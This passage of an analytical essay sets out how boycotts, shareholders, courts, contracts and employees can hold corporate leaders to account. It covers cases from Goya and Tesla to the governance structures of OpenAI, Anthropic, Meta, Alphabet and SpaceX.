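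Firms may also worry about their investors. *Boycotts and the bottom line* (Kellogg School of Management, 2011) reports that, in King's later study, a targeted firm's share price fell by an average of 0.5% when activists announced a boycott, and by another 0.7% for each day of national coverage. The first figure is uncertain. King's data show an average two-day change of −0.43%, with a standard deviation of 3.62, and his analysis covers 177 targets. An average that far from zero would occur about one time in nine even if the announcements had no effect.

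The 37% success rate is probably too high for boycotts in general. King found his boycotts in national newspapers, so he missed those the papers didn't mention, most of which presumably failed. In a later paper, he says more cautiously that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. It is also unclear whether coverage causes concessions, since journalists may pay more attention to boycotts that already look likely to win.

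A firm's concessions may cost it little. In 2001 the civil rights campaigner Jesse Jackson called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that he said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to raise its budget for spending with minority businesses by 35%. The campaign succeeded, but Toyota could make these concessions without changing how it made or sold cars. We cannot tell from King's results how many firms would give up a profitable line of business.

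Firms can also protect their reputations without giving in to a boycott. A Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes it considered indecent, and after two months the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional American values on television. McDonnell and King describe how boycotted companies publicise their good works, which makes the accusation less damaging without answering it.

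Each boycott also competes with others for attention. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) counts 213 boycotts reported in the six largest American newspapers between 1990 and 2007, whereas a single campaign against President Trump started boycotts of more than 50 companies in about 200 days. King has suggested that companies in this situation might do better to wait for the public to lose interest.

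Boycotts may still have effects that their organisers did not ask for. Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* describes research finding that politicians returned a larger share of a company's campaign contributions after activists boycotted it. Losing access to politicians may hurt a company more than the lost sales do.

### Beans and electric cars

Researchers can now use individual purchase records to check whether boycotters do what they say. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin American food brand in the United States, praised President Trump. His critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott". *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) uses these records to measure the combined effect on sales. The boycott dominated media coverage and social media, but Goya's sales rose temporarily,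 by 22% according to INFORMS's *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?*

The increase in Goya's sales disappeared within three weeks. Sales had risen by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, but SciTechDaily reports that the new buyers there did not keep buying the brand. In heavily Democratic counties, the boycott had a modest effect that lasted up to eight weeks. Latino customers, who are the core of Goya's market and tend to vote Democratic, did not significantly reduce their purchases. Tuchman says in Bomgardner's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* that even a big scandal doesn't seem to affect sales for very long.

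In 2023, by contrast, conservatives boycotted Bud Light over a promotion with a transgender influencer, and over the next three months American households spent about 28% less on the beer than in the same period of earlier years. Hirschman would have recognised at least two differences between the cases: Bud Light's critics included many of its regular customers, and they could find a very similar beer on the same shelf.

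The largest estimate of this kind concerns Tesla, the electric car company run by Elon Musk. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) used monthly registrations of new vehicles from March 2020 to April 2025 to compare American counties with more and fewer Democratic voters, before and after Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022. They reasoned that an ageing range of cars or stronger competition should put off buyers of both parties, while Musk's support for Republicans should mainly put off Democrats.

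A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because Democratic counties were already buying more and more Teslas relative to Republican ones. The researchers therefore used two other methods, one of which projected the earlier trend forward in a straight line. Before October 2022, Tesla registrations in a hypothetical all-Democratic county rose relative to those in an all-Republican one by about 0.15 a month for every 10,000 vehicles. Afterwards, they fell relative to the all-Republican county by about 0.05 a month. Growth in registrations of other electric and hybrid cars sped up by almost as much as Tesla's slowed down, which suggests that most of the lost buyers went to a rival.

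The other method used the gap between Tesla's registrations and those of other electric and hybrid cars. Before October 2022, this gap had changed at much the same rate in Democratic and Republican counties, but afterwards it shifted in favour of the other cars in Democratic ones. The straight-line method put Tesla's lost sales by April 2025 at 1.02 million cars, or 67% of the number it actually sold in the period, and this method put them at 1.26 million, or 83%.

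Together with Tesla's actual sales, they imply that without Musk's politics the company would have sold about a million cars a year in the United States. Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) points out that Tesla's American sales peaked at around 671,000 in 2023, and the analysts Axios consulted were sceptical. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla could have made that many cars, but this doesn't show that enough people would have bought them. Other carmakers were bringing out more electric models at the time, and these may have appealed most to people in Democratic counties, where many electric car buyers live. If so, the second method would count some sales that Tesla was going to lose anyway as losses caused by Musk. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Musk's politics probably cost Tesla a great many sales, though perhaps not a million.

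Even so, customers did not get rid of Musk. Fortune (2025) reports that investors pleaded with him in early 2025 to step back from his government job and pay more attention to Tesla. He left the job in May. In November, Tesla's shareholders approved, with more than 75% of the vote, a new pay award for him worth up to about $1 trillion in shares if the company meets very ambitious targets over ten years. Musk could vote his own stake of about 15%, but most of the votes cast by other shareholders must have supported him too. Many of them apparently cared more about the robots and driverless taxis they expected Musk to build than about Tesla's lost car sales.

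### Customers compared with voters

The obvious problem with Mises's comparison with elections, which he acknowledged, is that the rich have more votes. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the highest-earning tenth of American households accounted for about half of all consumer spending. At that rate, one of those households spends on average as much as about nine households in the other nine-tenths. Mises replied that people become rich by serving consumers well, so their extra votes are the result of an earlier election. This is a poor defence of inherited wealth. It also does little to justify giving fewer votes to someone who needs heating as much as her neighbours do but can pay less for it.

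When people want different things, customers have an advantage over voters. If 5% of shoppers want dairy-free cheese, some firm will probably make it, and the other 95% can ignore it. A party with 5% of the vote may get nothing. But customers cannot make decisions for one another. If 60% of them refuse to buy clothes from a factory that poisons a river, the factory can go on selling to the other 40%, perhaps at a lower price. If 60% of voters feel the same way and elect a government that acts on it, the government can stop the pollution.

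Voters also include many people who are affected by a firm but buy nothing from it, such as those who live beside the river. Buying a firm's products doesn't give customers a formal say in it either, unless they own the firm, as members of a building society do.

The table shows where each group is weaker by comparing them on the three links that make up p, the chance of a sanction in the deterrence condition.

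| Link | Voters | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| People learn of the misconduct | Opposition parties search for it, but most voters pay little attention | They notice faults in the product, but seldom see harm to others |
| Enough of them act | Voting is cheap, but an election comes only every few years and the challenger has to win | They can leave at any time and in any number, but leaving may be costly |
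| The leader suffers | Defeat removes the leader from office | The firm loses money, and its board or shareholders decide whether to remove the leader |

The second link is in some ways stronger for customers. A government with a comfortable majority can lose a few points of support and keep all its power, but a firm with a profit margin of 5% may be in trouble if it loses a tenth of its revenue. The loss also affects the firm within months.

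Customers are weakest at the third link. Suppose they were certain to discover some misconduct and leave in large numbers, but the chief executive had only a one-in-ten chance of being dismissed or otherwise suffering for it. Then p could not be higher than 0.1, and she would be deterred only if she feared losing more than ten times what she gained. If she also controlled most of the shareholders' votes, her chance of losing the job would be close to zero, however many customers left.

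## Who can appoint, dismiss or sue the leaders of an AI developer?

Unlike customers, shareholders could in principle hold a company's leaders to account, since they usually elect the board that can dismiss the chief executive. Most of the companies that build the most capable AI are controlled differently. Founders with extra votes control Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. A charitable foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Anthropic's founders share control with an independent trust.

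### Why shareholders seldom control managers

Shareholders often have little control even when every share carries one vote. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance by who controlled them. In 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, no shareholder owned enough shares to have control, so the managers had it. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, owned about a third of 1% of its shares.

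Before each annual meeting, managers sent shareholders forms for assigning their votes to a committee the managers had picked. A shareholder who disliked this could throw the form away, which changed nothing, or pay to contact thousands of strangers, the collective action problem Olson later described. The managers therefore in effect chose the board that was supposed to supervise them.

Such managers are not completely safe from removal. Investment funds now own large blocks of shares, and a challenger who persuades them can win seats on the board. In 2021 a small fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, got three of its candidates onto the board against management's wishes. A hostile bidder can also buy enough shares to replace the directors.

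Dual-class shares, which give founders or insiders more votes per share than other owners, remove both threats. Suppose each of a founder's shares carries k votes and every other share carries one, and let s be the fraction of all the shares that the founder owns. The founder has a majority when ks > 1 − s, which means

**s > 1 / (k + 1)**

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each, as is common, and all other shares carry one, the founder needs only slightly more than 9.1% of the shares to hold a majority of the votes. A founder can therefore sell nine-tenths of the company and still win every vote. Engine No. 1 would have lost at such a company even if every other shareholder had supported it.

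Having more than one class of shares used to be unusual. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg has over 60% of the votes at Meta, according to *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), an article for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform. The board could formally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace the board. At Alphabet, which owns Google, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes but leave the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to run the company day to day. Unlike Zuckerberg, Pichai therefore answers to shareholders who can remove him,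 but only to Page and Brin.

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. According to its prospectus, only the holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove Elon Musk as chief executive or chairman. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that Musk holds around 94% of those shares and controls roughly 85% of all votes. In *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026), Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk calls the provision uncommon. Controlling shareholders usually leave dismissal to the board and rely on their power to replace the board. A board with that authority can at least force a founder to overrule it in public, which SpaceX's board apparently cannot do.

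Shareholders in SpaceX also have few ways to go to court. They have to take disputes to arbitration and can't bring class actions. Texas law also lets the company block shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock from suing on its behalf. At the offer price, which valued SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion, 3% was worth $53 billion. By contrast, a man with nine Tesla shares once sued over Musk's pay and won, although a higher court later reinstated the pay package. Bruce Herbert, an investment manager, says in The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights* that SpaceX "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously". The restrictions on lawsuits are untested and may not hold, and lawyers in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect investors to challenge them.

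Founders can sometimes influence the law as well as their own company's rules. Renta says that in 2025 Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, made insiders' conflicts of interest harder to challenge after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies elsewhere. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, Cohen attributes technology founders' power partly to such legal manoeuvring over corporate governance. Michels expected leaders to outlast the rules that members made to restrain them, but these founders wrote many of the rules themselves before the other members joined.

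### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to more if the company's value rose enough. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. The foundation also holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors, regardless of the size of its stake.

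The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can order the company to halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

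A foundation cannot supervise a company very independently if the same people run both. When the deal closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Having two such directors is an improvement, but they cannot outvote the others.

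The foundation has no voting members. Its directors choose their own successors, so neither OpenAI's customers nor the public the foundation exists to benefit can vote them out. In court in 2026, OpenAI's lawyers emphasised that the nonprofit's board still ran the company (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). If so, the power to dismiss Altman belongs to a small group that includes him and answers only to two state officials. An earlier board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within a week.

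The terms may change again when OpenAI sells shares to the public. In May 2026 it was preparing to do so late that year, though analysts thought the sale could be delayed until 2027.

### Anthropic's founders and trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes two shares that the public cannot buy. One belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The other belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect four of the seven directors. The founders' company uses its share to decide who gets the other three seats, so public shareholders cannot decide who fills any of the seven.

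The founders each have one vote on how to use their joint share. If they cannot reach a majority, the share is split the same way as the public's votes, so ordinary investors might occasionally settle a disagreement among the founders. This could not happen if all seven founders voted on a yes-or-no question, because one side would have a majority.

The founders' control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, which add up to 1.7 billion shares, or roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and together they would still hold 50.1% of the votes afterwards. This voting arrangement starts to lapse if the number of founders remaining stays below three for 90 days. A 450-day transition then follows, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable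 Catastrophic AI Incident*. After that, Anthropic will elect its board in three groups for three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace the board.

Anthropic's trust has seats for five people with no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 it had four trustees: the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Like the directors of OpenAI's foundation, the trustees do not answer to any electorate.

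NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors and clients that the same could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could (quoted in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). On paper she seems to be right, since four of the seven directors are enough to dismiss a chief executive.

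How much the trust restrains the founders depends on who can change it. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees have their own class of shares for a few special votes, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. So the trust may stay independent only as long as the founders and employees want it to, though needing the employees' agreement restrains the founders somewhat.

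The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is the chief executive's sister and one of the executives the board supervises.

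At all five companies in the table, directors have to approve most changes to the company's constitution before shareholders vote on them.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Whose consent a change in the rules needs | What customers can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation, whose directors choose their successors | The board, or the foundation by replacing the board | The board's, with notice to two attorneys general of significant changes | Leave, or bring an individual claim |
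| Anthropic | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | The board | The founders' on most matters; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Leave, or claim under the contract |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, though Zuckerberg can replace it | Zuckerberg's | Leave, or claim under the contract |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | Page and Brin's, if they vote together | Leave, or claim under the contract |
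| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Musk | Musk's | Leave, or claim under the contract |

### Who can enforce a public purpose?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. But only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by an AI model may be able to sue over the injury, but not over the company's failure to benefit humanity.

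Even shareholders can sue to enforce a company's purpose only if they together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% was worth about $17 billion. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, $2 million was about 24,000 shares, which many investment funds and some individuals could afford. Selling shares to the public therefore made Anthropic's purpose much easier to enforce in court, although it gave the buyers almost no say in elections.

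A shareholder who sued would probably still lose. The statute protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. It doesn't specify how much weight each interest deserves, so directors could defend releasing a risky model early because the revenue would pay for safety research, or holding it back because caution served the mission. A judge would struggle to reject either defence under that test. The company has to report to shareholders on its purpose at least every two years, but Delaware doesn't require an outsider to check the report.

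Ordinary companies have even less obligation to outsiders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that the directors should consider the damage Meta did to the wider economy, because most of its shareholders also owned shares in other companies. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2024. The public benefit form at least lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of outsiders, and protects them if shareholders complain, but it leaves the decision to the directors.

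### What Musk v. OpenAI shows about standing

A charity has no shareholders, so somebody else has to enforce its purpose. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, tried to do this as a donor. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company, saying they had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. He wanted the court to remove both men from their posts, unwind the restructuring and send more than $130 billion back to the nonprofit.

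OpenAI replied that a donor had no standing, or legal right to sue. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* sets out why Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in January 2026. Only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in the state until 1964, when the California Supreme Court allowed people with a "sufficient special interest" in a trust to sue as well. It did so partly because attorneys general could not police every charity alone. In 2005 another California court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, for failing to properly fill a professorship the donor had funded. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk could sue too, even though he had donated much of the money through intermediaries.

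Standing allowed Musk to sue, but to win he still had to show that he had given the money on specific terms. A law professor told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit company.

The trial did not settle that question. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two to sue for unjust enrichment. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that the jury therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

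These time limits make it harder to hold leaders to account for gradual change. OpenAI created its subsidiary in 2019, took $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023 and restructured in 2025. Musk testified that he had waited because he believed Altman's reassurances. OpenAI's lawyers said he had known of the plans since 2017 and had wanted a for-profit company himself. Whoever was right, a donor may have little evidence of harm at the first sign of trouble and may run out of time to sue while waiting for more.

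The case did force OpenAI's leaders to explain themselves. Altman testified, and the court published extracts from Brockman's private notes, including one from 2017 in which he wrote that it would be wrong to "steal" the nonprofit from Musk. Users and journalists had no power to obtain documents like these. But few people could have brought this lawsuit. Musk was a large early donor, the world's richest man and the owner of a rival AI company, and he might have gained commercially if OpenAI had lost. A ChatGPT subscriber paying $20 a month has not made a charitable gift. The 1964 decision deliberately barred the general public from bringing such suits, to protect charities from harassment.

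### What the contract leaves to customers

Customers can sue under their contract with the company, but the company writes it. Under OpenAI's terms for American consumers, most disputes go to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and customers cannot bring claims as a group. They can still use a small claims court, or opt out of arbitration within 30 days of accepting the terms. The terms also limit what OpenAI has to pay, where the law allows, to $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, the limit is $240.

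Anthropic's consumer terms also limited damages in 2025, but they sent disputes to California courts instead of arbitration. European consumers can generally sue in their own courts regardless of the contract.

A ban on group claims matters most when a company harms a lot of people slightly. If it overcharged 10 million customers by $20 each, $200 million would be at stake, but hardly any customers would bring a separate claim for $20. In a class action, lawyers could bring one case for everybody and take their fee from the total, so no customer would have to organise or pay for anything. Class actions are therefore one of the better solutions to the collective action problem.

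In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court allowed companies to use arbitration clauses to stop customers from joining class actions. Vincent and Liza Concepcion had sued AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. The court held that federal law protected AT&T's clause, even though California's courts considered such clauses unfair.

Lawyers can make arbitration clauses expensive for a company by signing up thousands of customers and filing all their claims at once, because the company usually pays most of the fees for each arbitration. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement in 2021 after more than 75,000 people, mostly users of its Echo speakers, filed individual claims. Law360 suggests that SpaceX could face similar mass claims from its shareholders. But this tactic works only if lawyers can find thousands of people with the same complaint, and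 the arbitrators can award money but not dismiss anyone.

People who never accepted a developer's terms of use are not bound by them, so someone defamed by a chatbot she has never used may be freer to sue the developer than a paying customer is.

### The case for insulating leaders

The companies have reasons for giving shareholders so little power. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that it may make decisions that hurt the share price. This fits Grant and Keohane's doubt that shareholders will object when a firm profits at outsiders' expense. A board that investors could replace would find it harder to hold back a dangerous model if doing so would cost $10 billion.

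Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands, and a hostile buyer can more easily take over a company whose shares carry all the votes. SpaceX argues instead that Musk has been a driving force behind its growth and innovation.

Some evidence suggests that dual-class shares do not hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can insist on extra votes when investors are desperate to buy, so the most promising companies may be the most likely to have dual-class shares. These returns also don't measure how the companies treated anyone other than investors.

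Investors have hardly resisted how these companies are run. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price, though some of the demand may not reflect approval. The law professor Ann Lipton says in The Standard that most fund managers would find it very difficult not to buy SpaceX, because it would be such a large part of the market. A fund manager who avoids it will look bad if the price soars. Shareholders without votes can threaten to sell, but that threat is weak too if many of them feel they have to own the shares.

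In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years, the company had resisted shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Those shareholders were asking for more caution, and Zuckerberg had the votes to ignore them. This is awkward for the argument that leaders should be insulated from shareholders, which is strongest if shareholders are the main source of pressure to behave badly.

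Musk described a better balance in 2025, when he said he wanted enough control over Tesla to keep it on a good course, but not so much that nobody could remove him if he went crazy. He has more control than that at SpaceX. Anthropic spreads its founders' votes among seven people, which guards against one of them going crazy. It protects less against all seven making the same mistake, which may well happen among people who founded a company together and have worked closely for years.

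### Who can withdraw a promise?

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The policy was voluntary, and only the company's insulated leaders could enforce it, but it gave customers, employees and regulators a standard for judging the company.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under the version then in force, the chief executive and another executive proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The board did not need the trust's consent, although the trust could later have replaced directors it disagreed with. Customers who had chosen Anthropic partly because of the pledge could cancel their subscriptions, but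 they had no vote and no contractual right to the old policy.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but the same argument was available in 2023, and the pledge was meant to restrain the people who have now decided that this argument outweighs it.

Since 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Each developer still decides what to promise. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general is harder to abandon than such a framework, because the attorneys general can go to court to enforce it.

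The change also shows the limits of the founders' votes, which protect them from shareholders who would object to a costly pause but do not stop customers from moving to a rival that keeps going. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its competitors unless it uses AI to speed up its own research.

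## Can employees restrain an AI developer?

An AI developer's leaders can ignore most of their shareholders, but they need their staff to train models. Although employment gives them no formal say, employees are in other ways the closest thing many of these companies have to an active membership.

### Why employees have leverage

In November 2023 OpenAI had about 770 employees, while roughly 100 million people used ChatGPT each week. A group of 770 can organise over a weekend using its work messaging system. Employees also see problems before customers do, and rational ignorance hardly affects those who test the model, because they learn about it as part of their job. In a 2024 letter reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of AI companies wrote that, without effective government oversight, people like them were "among the few" who could hold the companies accountable.

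Staff are also hard to replace. A company that loses 1% of its customers loses about 1% of its revenue, but if it loses the 1% of its staff who know how to train its largest model, it may fall months behind whichever rival hires them. Demand for their skills gives researchers some of the protection that Strauss looked for in unions. They can criticise their leaders with less fear for their livelihoods than the construction workers could, because the construction workers' business agent also handed out the jobs.

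However, employees' shares give them a financial reason not to restrain the company. Suppose an engineer owns $4 million of vested shares, which she keeps if she leaves, and will receive another $3 million over three years if she stays. If the company delays a model for safety reasons and its share price falls by 10%, she loses $700,000. If she resigns in protest, she loses the $3 million. She therefore has a much stronger reason to oppose leaders who damage the company than to oppose those who enrich it at outsiders' expense. Grant and Keohane had the same doubt about shareholders.

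### How OpenAI's staff brought Altman back

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Anonymous sources cited by Fortune (2023) said Altman had clashed with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, over how fast to commercialise AI and how to reduce possible harm to the public. The board gave staff little detail about the dismissal.

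Investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated, and Microsoft, the largest of them, then offered him a job. On Monday OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that their letter began with around 500 signatures and had more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of the 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Within five days of dismissing Altman, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

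The employees had few of the usual difficulties with collective action. Microsoft's offer of jobs meant they could all leave together without losing their incomes, unlike relatives who stay on WhatsApp because nobody wants to move first. They could watch the number of signatures rise, so each new signatory took less of a risk than the last. Many also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal had put in doubt a deal that would let them sell some of their shares and valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

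Investors were also pressing the board. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* says that they were still trying to bring Altman back and that Microsoft had signalled it would not object. But the staff's threat was probably the hardest to resist, because carrying it out would have left the directors in charge of a company with 23 employees.

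In one sense the employees held the board to account. Their letter accused the directors of endangering OpenAI's mission, and the directors, who had not explained themselves well, lost their seats. But the board was the only body with the legal power to remove Altman, and the employees used their greater strength to restore him. Directors of other AI developers now know that dismissing a popular chief executive may drive away most of their staff, which lowers the chance of a sanction in the deterrence condition.

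Staff could in principle use the same threat against a chief executive. This would be harder to organise, because they would need somewhere else to go and someone else to rally around. They might also expect the chief executive's departure to reduce the value of their shares.

### Google's drone contract and its pledge

Five years earlier, Google's employees had already put pressure on their own leaders over the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon as part of its targeting. Staff asked Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that thousands signed a petition and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance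 that violated internationally accepted norms.

This is the clearest case of employees restraining an AI developer. They gave up a potentially lucrative line of business for the sake of people who were neither staff nor customers, and a small fraction of the workforce was enough. The effect on the drone programme was much smaller because Amazon and Microsoft took over the work (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

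In February 2025 Google removed the pledge, less than seven years after making it. Like Anthropic's promise to pause, it was a policy that the company's leaders could withdraw without anyone's consent, including that of the employees who had won it.

### Letters during the Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models because it wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

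Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and the total later approached 900. The signatories argued that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter as saying that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

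The letter showed employees where their counterparts stood, but it could not bind the companies. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Customers had also protested, so employees were not the only source of pressure.

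The Decoder reports that more than 100 AI employees at Google asked the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits. Dean was sympathetic. He and more than 30 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. Google nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". When news of the deal leaked, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the number later reached about a thousand. The company told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

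The contract includes wording close to what employees wanted. It says that Google's technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts told Fortune that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, and one of them said that Google must remove technical safeguards that get in the way of lawful uses.

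A former employee who resigned over Maven said that layoffs had since weakened tech workers, and that companies hoped AI might replace some of them. She also said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. A current researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal, or even the letter opposing it. The leaders of Michels' SPD had a similar advantage because they controlled the party press. By now, Google could also point out that its rivals had accepted similar terms, and that the government had punished the one company that refused.

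In May 2026 some of DeepMind's London staff tried to build a more permanent organisation by asking Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The unions would represent around 1,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). In a vote open only to CWU members at DeepMind, 98% backed the move, Computer Weekly reports. The staff behind the request wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the weapons pledge. Google turned down the request but offered to meet through the conciliation service ACAS, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

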